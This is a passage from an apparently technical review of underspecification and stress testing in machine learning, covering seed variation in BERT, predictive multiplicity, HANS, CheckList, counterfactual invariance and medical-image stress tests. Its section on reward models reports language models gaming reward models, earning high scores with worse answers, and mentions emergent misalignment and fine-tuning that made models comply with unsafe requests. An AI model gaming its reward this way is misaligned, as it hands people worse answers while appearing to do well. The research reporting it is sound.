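BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained its large version, with 340 million parameters, five times on the same text, then fine-tuned each of the five 20 times for each of two tasks. In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. The stress test was contrastive. It took a short sentence about someone in a given occupation, such as a doctor, and swapped the doctor for a woman or a man. The measure for each occupation was a difference such as

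s(doctor, woman) − s(doctor, man)

Here s(doctor, woman) is the model's similarity rating for two sentences that differ only in those words. If the model doesn't associate the occupation with either gender, the difference should be about zero. The researchers correlated these differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. Across the 100 versions, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although their held-out scores were all between 0.87 and 0.90.

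The other task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Held-out accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. These correlations measure how closely a model's associations follow the employment figures, not how strong the associations are, so a model with a correlation of 0.7 could still have small differences for every occupation.

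In both tasks, held-out scores were only weakly related to reliance on gender, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08. Versions from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, especially in the pronoun task. A developer who downloads a pretrained model may therefore inherit a tendency that repeated fine-tuning does not remove.

The five pretrained models also differed on StereoSet, a test of whether language models prefer stereotyped completions of a text. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the range among the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020. The leaderboard compared models of different sizes and designs, but some of its ranking could have been due to random seeds. The same BERT models also varied on tests of sentence inference.

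### Hospital records and genetic scores

Another model predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using five seeds for each of three network designs. Their held-out scores, which combine the share of injuries caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 34.6 to 36.6.

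Predictions were supposed to depend on the patient's body rather than the hospital's routine. For example, staff usually take a full set of blood tests in the morning and order extra, smaller sets for patients who need closer monitoring. The researchers shifted all the times in each record by a fixed number of hours, and in a further test they also removed every blood test outside a basic panel. Performance fell and the versions' scores spread further apart, most when the researchers made both changes.

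A drop in performance does not by itself breach the contract, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed blood tests contained real medical information, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge. The differences between versions are more informative. Two versions with the same design but different seeds responded very differently to the changes, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. Their reliance on the time of day also seems to have been unnecessary, because a model trained without it performed equally well on held-out data.

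In the genetics experiment, the arbitrary choice was which genetic variants to use. A *polygenic risk score* predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so developers often keep just one from each such cluster. D'Amour and colleagues used data mainly from British participants in the UK Biobank to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants from the clusters.

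All 1,000 scores performed similarly on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.20, so a score's rank in the British group accounts for only about 2% of the variation in its rank in the other group. The usual software method for choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice on British participants and no better on the others. The experiment did not involve neural networks or random seeds. The same problem appeared in an even simpler model of a simulated epidemic, where very different forecasts fitted the early case numbers.

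### Predictive multiplicity

Models with equal accuracy can disagree on ordinary cases as well as on stress tests. Two skin classifiers that each get 100 of the same 1,000 photographs wrong may disagree on none of them, if their errors coincide, or on as many as 200, if their errors do not overlap. *Predictive multiplicity* means that models with about the same accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same person.

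Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of it. Take a baseline model f, a set F* of models within a chosen tolerance of its accuracy, and n people. Then

discrepancy = max over g in F* of (1/n) Σ_i 1[g(x_i) ≠ f(x_i)]

ambiguity = (1/n) Σ_i max over g in F* of 1[g(x_i) ≠ f(x_i)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developers switched to a single rival. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one rival would change, so it is never smaller than the discrepancy.

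Marx and colleagues studied COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. They compared a baseline model with competing models that were at most one percentage point less accurate. Switching to a single competing model could change up to 17% of predictions (the discrepancy), and 44% of predictions changed under at least one competing model (the ambiguity). For violent reoffending, the ambiguity was 72.9% among African-Americans and 37.2% among white defendants, so an arbitrary choice of model could affect one group much more than the other. Models can also conflict in their risk estimates when their yes-or-no answers match. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two classifiers with matching answers estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%.

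Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, looked for the same problem in medical imaging. They trained 1,500 models, with 50 versions for each combination of dataset and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. In their main comparison, all but two versions were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Yet the share of images that received different diagnoses from different versions ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound.

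The standard for instability was strict, since an image counted as unstable if even one of the 50 versions disagreed. In one ultrasound experiment, the measured accuracies differed by as much as 16 points, so the versions were probably hard to distinguish partly because the test set was small, and not only because the models were similar.

Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several versions of a model and sending a case to a doctor when the versions disagree. This catches diagnoses that depend on the seed, but not those that every version gets wrong. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) instead reduce disagreement by correcting mislabelled or unusual cases and local biases in the models. They then combine the results into one model that people can interpret.

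Whether arbitrary predictions are unfair depends partly on whether people can get another decision elsewhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that a job applicant rejected by one company's model may succeed at another company, while a defendant or patient often gets only one decision. Some variation between employers' models may help applicants, because a single shared model would reject the same people everywhere.

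### What survives retraining

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress result describes an individual trained model, not its architecture or training method. The result therefore doesn't justify trust in a retrained version. Developers have to repeat the stress test after retraining, even if the held-out score is unchanged.

Testing a claim about a training recipe requires several trained models, often more than researchers can afford. If ten models all satisfy a contract, the recipe could still produce a failing model up to 26% of the time, because at that rate ten out of ten would pass by luck about once in twenty attempts. With fifty passes, the limit falls to about 6%. Most of the ensembles in the study had between 5 and 30 models, enough to detect large variation but not to show that a contract holds reliably.

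Developers could instead train several versions and keep the one with the best stress result, but that works only for the behaviour they tested. On ImageNet-C, performance on one corruption was a weak predictor of performance on another. Averaging the versions doesn't solve the problem in general either, because the average includes versions that behave badly. D'Amour and colleagues prefer to build the requirement into the pipeline, as in the kidney model whose inputs excluded the time of day.

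The low correlations with held-out scores are less surprising given that the researchers deliberately compared models with nearly equal scores. The tiny differences that remain are mostly noise, which cannot predict much. Held-out accuracy may still be useful for comparing models of very different quality. For example, BiT beat ResNet-50 on both ordinary and corrupted images.

In other ways the study probably understates the problem. Most of its experiments changed only the seed, but developers also make arbitrary choices about learning rates, the order of processing and when to stop training. Any of these choices could lead to other members of F*.

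### Speech, language and reward models since 2025

Newer models have long superseded ResNet-50, BERT and the others in the study. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, repeated the protocol with Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech. They fine-tuned it on audiobook recordings six times, each with a different random seed. The share of words it got wrong differed between versions by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The version that scored best on audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice.

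The seed also affected the gap in the system's performance between ethnic groups. In nine runs with three seeds and three levels of audio compression, the seed explained 85% of the variation in that gap and the compression level 8%. For the gaps by age and gender, however, compression explained most of the variation. The seed mattered more than compression on 23 of 30 measures with 460 hours of speech, but on only 6 with a more varied set of 960 hours.

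Fine-tuning can also make a model's safety depend on the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on harmless instructions, training each model five times on each dataset, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, two versions of a Llama model complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Yet fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe on average in every combination of model and dataset, so the main conclusion did not depend on the seed.

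Some of the variation in such results comes from the test rather than the training. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its score can change when the same test is repeated. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine fixed models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, particularly on mathematics tests with only 30 or 40 questions. Repeating the test reduces this noise, but measuring the variation between trained models requires retraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) avoided random word choice and found that scores still varied between training runs by about twice the uncertainty from having only 1,000 test questions.

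The seed can even reverse a conclusion. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same reward and measured how its behaviour depended on the altered information. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant. A team that trained only one model could have reported a significant effect in either direction.

Other experiments found much more stability. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and found the language models largely stable, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that such models give to the next word. Late in training, larger models with different seeds became more alike again, but smaller ones did not. Agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones, which suggests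 that average similarity could hide differences on unusual inputs.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code by reinforcement learning, using three random seeds. The standard deviation of scores across seeds was below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison between training methods gave the same result with each seed, including for how often programs ran out of time or memory.

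A failure can also persist across models that fit the training data equally well. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated situations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one such fine-tuning but found no strong run that fitted the data as well and behaved better. The data may have largely determined this failure, though changing the schedule produces only some of the possible models.

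*Reward models* score a language model's answers in place of human raters. Training a language model on these scores is an especially hard test of the reward model, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores highly and so moves towards answers unlike those on which developers checked the reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task and size, from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The models had similar held-out accuracies, but their scores differed on the answers that any one of them ranked highest, especially between models from different pretraining runs. Combining several reward models helped, but the language model could still exploit errors that they shared.

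Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that even ten reward models that shared the same frozen language model and differed only in their final layer disagreed with each other. Retraining to fix known faults may replace them with others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model for counselling conversations that researchers retrained with about 15,000 extra examples of the tricks a language model had used against it. Its held-out accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. A language model trained against the new version again learned to earn high scores with worse answers, mostly by different tricks. The extra data may have caused the change in tricks as much as the new training run did, but the list of faults in the old reward model was a poor guide to the faults in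 the new one.

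## Altered sentences as tests of language models

A tester can replace one word in a sentence without changing the others, which is harder to do with the features of a photograph. But replacing one word can change the sentence's meaning, so the tester has to know whether the correct answer should change too. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed four ways to build such inputs, mostly for small models that classify text.

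### Meaningless additions and broken shortcuts

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The standard dataset, MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs. Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses.

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) began with the mistakes of one leading model. The researchers sorted a sample of its errors by apparent cause, such as many words shared by the two sentences (29%) or a word like "not" (13%), then wrote rules to generate new sentence pairs with the same features. Several rules add an obvious truth to a sentence, which does not change what follows from it. For example, one premise says that possibly no other country has had such a turbulent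 history, and the rule adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent."

The leading model got 74.2% of ordinary pairs right, but 47.2% when the researchers added "and true is true" and 39.5% when they added "and false is not true". Guessing would give 33%. The model got 15.1% right when the hypothesis replaced a word in the premise with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Replacing a word with its opposite does not always produce a contradiction, so the researchers had people check 100 of these pairs. At least two of the three annotators agreed with the label on 86% of them, so wrong labels cannot explain most of the failures.

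Of the six models tested, this one had the highest score on ordinary pairs but the lowest on the tests of word overlap, negation, numbers and spelling. This may be partly because the researchers had designed the tests around its mistakes.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models used a shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and only 261 contradict it. Their test set, HANS, has 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same.

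All four models in the study, including BERT, were nearly always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was usually below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT failed on every pair that swapped subject and object. On a sample of HANS, online workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the rule gave the right or wrong answer, so their mistakes probably had a different cause from the models'.

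When the researchers added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, most of the failures disappeared, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI did not fall. But BERT did not always generalize to new kinds of sentence. In one experiment, the added examples included passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis but none that did, and BERT then misclassified every passive sentence that did. A model trained on a test's templates may therefore pass without learning the intended rule.

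### Contrast sets and CheckList

A *contrast set* is made by making small edits to test items, usually so that the correct answer changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit items from ten existing test sets by hand. In one item, the task is to identify which of two events came first. The original text says that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once" NASA had picked her as an astronaut. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the events.

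Gardner and colleagues measured *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and its consistency was 77.8%. On questions about the order of events, another model's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 63.3%, and its consistency was 40.6%. Human readers did about as well on the edited film reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%), though their scores fell by 6.8 points on one reading test. The researchers note that contrast sets can reveal that a model follows a wrong rule but cannot confirm that it follows the right one, because nobody can write every possible edit.

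*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which adapts methods from software testing and combines three types of test. The table gives examples for a model that rates how positive a text is, with the failure rates of Google's commercial service at the time.

| Type of test | Example | Requirement | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral rating | 54.2% |
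| Invariance | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Same rating | 20.8% |
| Directional | Add "You are lame." to such a tweet | Rating no more positive | 34.6% |

Minimum-functionality tests are deliberately easy. Invariance and directional tests are contrastive, so they need no recorded correct rating.

Testing one skill at a time can expose failures that don't show up in ordinary test data. A version of BERT was right on 91.5% of the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

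CheckList also helped people find bugs. In an experiment with 18 practitioners, those given the list of skills and the test-writing software found an average of 6.2 significant bugs in two hours, compared with 2.2 for those without help. A Microsoft team used the method on its own commercial model, which it had already tested extensively, and found many new bugs.

### One hundred versions of BERT

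*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* also used these tests in its retraining experiments. All 100 versions of BERT trained on MNLI scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on most of the stress tests. The rank correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so standard accuracy was almost no help in choosing a version that would do well on HANS. Standard accuracy was more strongly correlated with accuracy on misspelled sentences, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.43.

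Results on HANS and on the word-overlap test by Naik and colleagues correlated at only about 0.2, even though both tests concern the same shortcut. This may be because HANS uses pairs in which all the words overlap, while the other test reduces the overlap by adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested 100 versions of BERT in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* and found that accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The 0% in the original HANS study was therefore the result for one trained model. Repairs can be just as variable. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding shortcuts so that training can discourage them. The method raised BERT's average accuracy on HANS pairs that defeat the word-overlap rule from 9.5% to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 18.9 points across three versions.

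### Counterfactual invariance

An invariance test covers only the edits that someone has made. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined the broader requirement behind it. Let Z be a feature that should not affect the output, such as a film's genre when a model estimates star ratings from reviews. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual invariance* to Z means that the predictor f gives both versions of the text the same output:

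f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

This must hold for every pair of values z and z′, except in cases with zero probability.

Nobody can observe both versions of a real review, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what statistical pattern an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the correct answer Y causes the text or the text causes Y.

With star ratings, the answer causes the text, because reviewers form an opinion and then write to express it. Among reviews with the same true rating, an invariant predictor's outputs must be independent of genre:

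f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

Suppose 80% of comedy reviews and 40% of horror reviews give good ratings. A predictor that ignores genre labels 90% of the good reviews and 10% of the bad ones as good. It will therefore label 74% of the comedy reviews as good, but 42% of the horror reviews. This difference comes from the ratings themselves. Developers who forced the two percentages to be equal would penalise a predictor that already ignores genre.

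The text causes the answer when a model predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful, because they read it before they vote. Here Z is whether the review is positive. Suppose that people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and that book buyers are also quicker to click "helpful". Positive reviews will then get more votes even if shoppers do not care about their tone. In this case, an invariant predictor's outputs must be independent of tone across all reviews:

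f(X) ⊥ Z

In an extreme example, every book review is positive, every clothing review is negative, and half of each are detailed. Book buyers find every review helpful, but clothes buyers find only the detailed ones helpful. A predictor that looks only at detail will label half the positive reviews and half the negative ones "helpful", as the condition requires. But among the reviews that shoppers found helpful, it will give that label to half the positive ones and all the negative ones, so the condition for star ratings would penalise the right predictor.

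The condition for star ratings can also apply when the text causes the answer, if the correlation came from the way someone selected the data.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by training BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one task, the model had to tell whether a review was about clothing, so the answer caused the text. When the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives, BERT's outputs changed less with the matching penalty than with no penalty, and more with the wrong one. The matching penalty also made accuracy more stable when the correlation between tone and answer changed, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training data.

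Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A predictor that ignores everything tone affects cannot use that detail. Users have to decide whether they want this invariance, because they cannot determine from the data which influences are legitimate.

A predictor can satisfy the right condition and still change its answer when someone edits a particular text. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proved that no condition of this kind guarantees invariance unless the predictor is constant, so testers still need altered sentences. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the theory to reward models, treating the length of an answer as the feature that should not affect its score.

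### Why invariance tests need a partner

A constant predictor, like the program that called every skin lesion benign, gives the same output c for every input, so

f(X(z)) = c = f(X(z′))

whatever the edit. It passes every invariance test and satisfies both of the statistical conditions, although it ignores the text completely. Training for invariance can produce such a model. When Veitch and colleagues made the penalty too strong on MNLI, the predictor gave every pair the same answer.

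A model that gives every input the same answer can also pass some directional tests. One such test requires that adding "You are lame." not make a rating more positive, and this model's rating never changes. A contrast set does catch the model if the edits change the correct answer, because the same answer can't be right for both versions, so its consistency is zero.

The standard test would also expose a constant predictor, which would get only about a third of MNLI right. But it could easily miss a model that handles one uncommon feature badly, so the test where the prediction should change has to involve the same feature as the test where it should stay the same.

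Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, could tell if two questions meant the same thing. It made no mistakes on pairs in which "not" changed the meaning, such as questions about becoming "a biased person" and "a person who is not biased". But it failed on 88.6% of pairs in which the meaning stayed the same, such as questions about becoming "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". A tester who had tried only the first kind of pair might have concluded that RoBERTa understood negation, when it may have treated any "not" as a change in meaning.

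Developers can train a model both to respond to relevant changes and to ignore irrelevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model to rank pairs of answers that differ in a relevant quality and to score pairs as ties when they differ only in irrelevant ways.

### Items chosen because a model failed

Some test sets consist of items that a particular model got wrong. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes how researchers built one such set, ANLI. Annotators wrote hypotheses to fool a model, and other people checked the labels of those that succeeded. The process ran for three rounds, each with a stronger model.

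In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that absolute scores on test sets built from a model's mistakes are meaningless as measures of ability. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Suppose models A and B are both right on 90% of ordinary items, and a tester keeps only the items that A gets wrong. A scores 0%. B also scores 0% if it makes the same mistakes as A, but 90% if its mistakes are unrelated to A's. B's score therefore measures how closely its mistakes match A's, even though the two models are equally accurate on ordinary items.

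People can fail such a test too. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, cite a finding that about 20% of examples in several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous. A careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority label, and a tester could build a test set entirely from such examples. Bowman and Dahl add that keeping only the examples a model gets wrong can remove whole skills that the model has already mastered from the test.

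The case for selecting hard items is that ordinary benchmarks stop being informative. "Dynabench", which presents a platform for collecting such items, argues that models reach the top of standard benchmarks quickly, partly by exploiting quirks in the data. Bowman and Dahl agree that this is a problem but want better ordinary benchmarks. They also see a role for contests that search for each model's weaknesses separately and compare how hard it is to find valid items that fool each one.

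Selected items can still refute a contract that allows no exceptions, since one valid counterexample is enough. They cannot show whether a model meets a contract to fail less than 1% of the time in ordinary use, because selection can greatly change the failure rate. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) searched for rewordings of exam questions that were likely to make a language model fail, without looking at the model's answers. The model failed on 20.02% of the selected rewordings and on 2.49% of a low-risk comparison group.

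HANS's designers did not use a model to select its examples, but the overall failure rate still depends on their choices. The word-overlap rule is wrong for half of the pairs in HANS, but for only about 11% of the pairs it applies to in MNLI's training data. BERT's failures on HANS are strong evidence that it used this rule, but they do not measure how often it would be wrong in practice.

Bowman also objects to citing old failures against new models. In 2017, the score of the best model in a well-known study of reading comprehension fell from 81 to 39 points when researchers added a distracting sentence to each passage. A 2019 model's score fell only from 89 to 69.

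### Results from 2025 and 2026

ANLI no longer defeats the strongest models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested Grok 4.7 on the first 400 items of several test sets, and the model got 77.9% of ANLI right, compared with 71.8% of ordinary MNLI. BERT scored higher than Grok on MNLI, probably because it had trained on that dataset and learned how its annotators labelled doubtful cases. The researchers also deleted all the nouns, which should make many of the questions impossible to answer. On MNLI, Grok kept 43% of its advantage over guessing. The remaining words may carry some legitimate information, so this figure is an upper limit on Grok's use of shortcuts.

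Language models can also judge short logical arguments almost perfectly. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 255 of 256 syllogisms written in ordinary words, though it gave a wrong explanation for 16 of them.

Researchers now often alter mathematics problems instead. Language models scored lower on GSM-Symbolic, which puts new names and numbers into school problems, and its makers took this as evidence that the models imitate patterns from their training data. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) retested 20 models and found a significant effect in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder and explained some or all of the drop for several models. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

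*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the 100 problems from which GSM-Symbolic was built. The stronger models performed well under most changes of format and wording, and irrelevant context made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

Typing errors still make language models less accurate. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated keyboard slips reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 95% to 79% on questions about everyday physical tasks, but only from 97% to 93% on school mathematics. The model's "thinking" mode, which reasons before answering, lost an average of 14.7 percentage points across the tasks. Each test had only 100 questions, so the smaller drops may be due to chance.

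Automatic edits also produce false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 rules, similar to CheckList's invariance and directional tests, in about 550,000 tests of GPT-4 and two other models. On average, the models broke the rules 18% of the time. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports a manual check of 937 of these apparent failures, of which only about 62% were real. If those cases were typical, the true failure rate was closer to 11%.

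Word overlap remains a problem for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even models trained to compare meanings perform poorly when two sentences share most of their words but differ in a detail.

Some of the clearest failures in recent models have come from tests in which the alteration changes the correct answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered 97 famous puzzles to make their answers obvious. Leading models did well on the hard originals but poorly on the easy versions, often because they reused steps from the original solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same problem with 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

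*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes an altered version of Fibonacci's problem about a growing population of rabbits, in which the first pair is "permanently infertile" and the population therefore cannot grow. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the familiar Fibonacci sequence, while a model that answered without reasoning first was correct. An invariance test would have missed this failure, because the reasoning model wrongly gave the same answer as for the original problem.

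## Altered medical images checked against real scanners

Real images from a new clinic or scanner are slow and expensive to collect, especially if each one needs a reliable diagnosis, so testers often alter images they already have. Failures on altered images can show that a model relies on the wrong cue, just as BERT's failures on HANS did. Predicting how well a model will work on a new scanner is harder. Researchers can check whether altered images predict this only by also running the same models on real images from that scanner.

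### Skin photographs from ordinary clinics

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained four classifiers to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles and tested them on seven sets of images. Three sets contained only photographs selected for quality. The other four came from routine practice at two medical centres in San Francisco. By the usual measures, the classifiers did at least as well as dermatologists.

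The main results come from testing one of the classifiers on 101 lesions that clinic staff had photographed for remote diagnosis. The classifier's confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but it was right on only 77.2% of the lesions. For 79 of the lesions, staff had taken several photographs during the same visit, for example from different angles. For 24 of these 79 lesions (30%), the classifier suspected melanoma in some photographs but not in others.

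The researchers also rotated and flipped single photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. Although the classifier had been trained on similar alterations, these changes reversed its answer for 16 of the 101 lesions (16%). Across the test sets, the share ranged from 6.5% to 22%.

Real repeat photographs therefore produced contradictory answers about twice as often as digital changes did. The comparison is rough, because the repeat photographs could also differ in magnification. But testing with only the digital changes would probably have underestimated how inconsistent the classifier was in the clinic. A clinic choosing between classifiers would also need to know whether those that perform best under digital changes perform best under real ones.

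### Changing the scanner in an existing image

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tested a more elaborate kind of alteration. They wanted to know how an X-ray would have looked if a different machine had taken it, or if the patient's recorded sex had been different. To produce such *counterfactual* images, they trained a causal generative model, which treats each image x as the product of two things:

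x = g(z, a)

Here a stands for recorded attributes, such as the scanner type, and z for *latent variables*, numbers that summarise everything else in the image, including the patient's anatomy. The network g, called a decoder, turns them into a picture. Making a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer z from the real image x and its actual attributes a.
2. Replace a with the new attributes a′, for example a different scanner.
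3. Decode the new image, x̂ = g(z, a′).

Because z stays the same, the new image should show the same patient. This model learns from thousands of images how pictures from two scanners differ, whereas a blur or a change of brightness follows a fixed formula. But z and a may not be fully separated. If z retains traces of the old scanner, the new image will too, and the test will understate the effect of changing scanners.

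### Matched real images

The chest X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection of over 160,000 images. Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using images from only one manufacturer, Philips or IDC, and then tested them on the other. In a second experiment they trained on one recorded sex and tested on the other. Each experiment produced 18 classifiers, using three network designs, three random seeds and two training groups.

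The performance measure was *average precision*, which is high when a classifier ranks images with pneumonia above those without. This score also depends on how common pneumonia is. A classifier that ranks images at random scores about 0.06 if 6% of them show pneumonia, but 0.02 if 2% do. A real test set with a smaller proportion of pneumonia cases could therefore lower a classifier's score even if the scanner had no effect.

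To prevent this, the researchers selected real images from the new scanner so that the mix of ages and pneumonia cases matched that of the ordinary test set. The matched Philips set had 6,179 images, 121 of them with pneumonia, and the IDC set had 2,542, 153 of them with pneumonia. The counterfactual sets had the same sizes and numbers of cases.

For mammograms, the researchers used EMBED, a collection of over 290,000 images. They trained nine classifiers to sort breast density into four categories using images from one scanner, then tested them on images from three others. Here they matched the real images by density alone and measured performance by AUROC.

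For comparison, they also applied five simple alterations to the ordinary test images: changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness and gamma (which mainly affects the mid-tones), and a blur. For each classifier, they calculated how much its score changed on the altered images and on the real ones:

Δ_altered = score(altered) − score(ordinary)

Δ_real = score(real, new scanner) − score(ordinary)

A good stress test is one for which the first number predicts the second.

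### How well the changes agreed

The table gives the ordinary correlation between the two changes and Kendall's τ, which is based only on their rank order. Each cell shows the result for counterfactual images, followed by the result for the strongest simple alteration where Stammel and colleagues report one. The last column gives the share of cases in which the counterfactual and real changes went in the same direction.

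| What changed | Correlation | Kendall's τ | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 vs 0.30 | 0.49 vs 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 vs about 0.47 | 0.70 vs at most 0.36 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-rays | 0.95 vs 0.44 | 0.83 vs 0.43 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | 0.53 | 96% |

Classifiers trained on IDC images performed worse on Philips images. Estimates of this drop from the counterfactual images were off by 0.017 on average. Estimates from the simple alterations were off by 0.041 to 0.045 because they were consistently too small. Classifiers trained on Philips images performed better on IDC images than on Philips images. Only the counterfactual images showed this gain, although the average error was slightly smaller for blur (0.031) than for the counterfactual images (0.032).

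The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because it combines one change of scanner that did harm with another that helped. A test that could only tell these two situations apart would already produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ shows how much this matters. It compares classifiers in pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eighteen classifiers form 153 pairs, and 81 of these contain one classifier from each training group. A test that ordered all 81 correctly but ranked the classifiers within each group at random would have an average τ of 81/153, or 0.53. The ranking from the counterfactual images had a τ of 0.49. The images predicted which change of scanner would do harm, but this result is no evidence that they could identify the classifier that would handle it best.

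The other chest experiments are more encouraging, because the counterfactual images probably had some success in ranking classifiers that faced the same change. A hospital would need such a ranking to choose between products for its own scanner. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, well above the 0.53 that separating the two groups could explain. When both attributes changed, τ was 0.83, compared with the 0.77 that would come from perfectly separating the four groups of nine classifiers.

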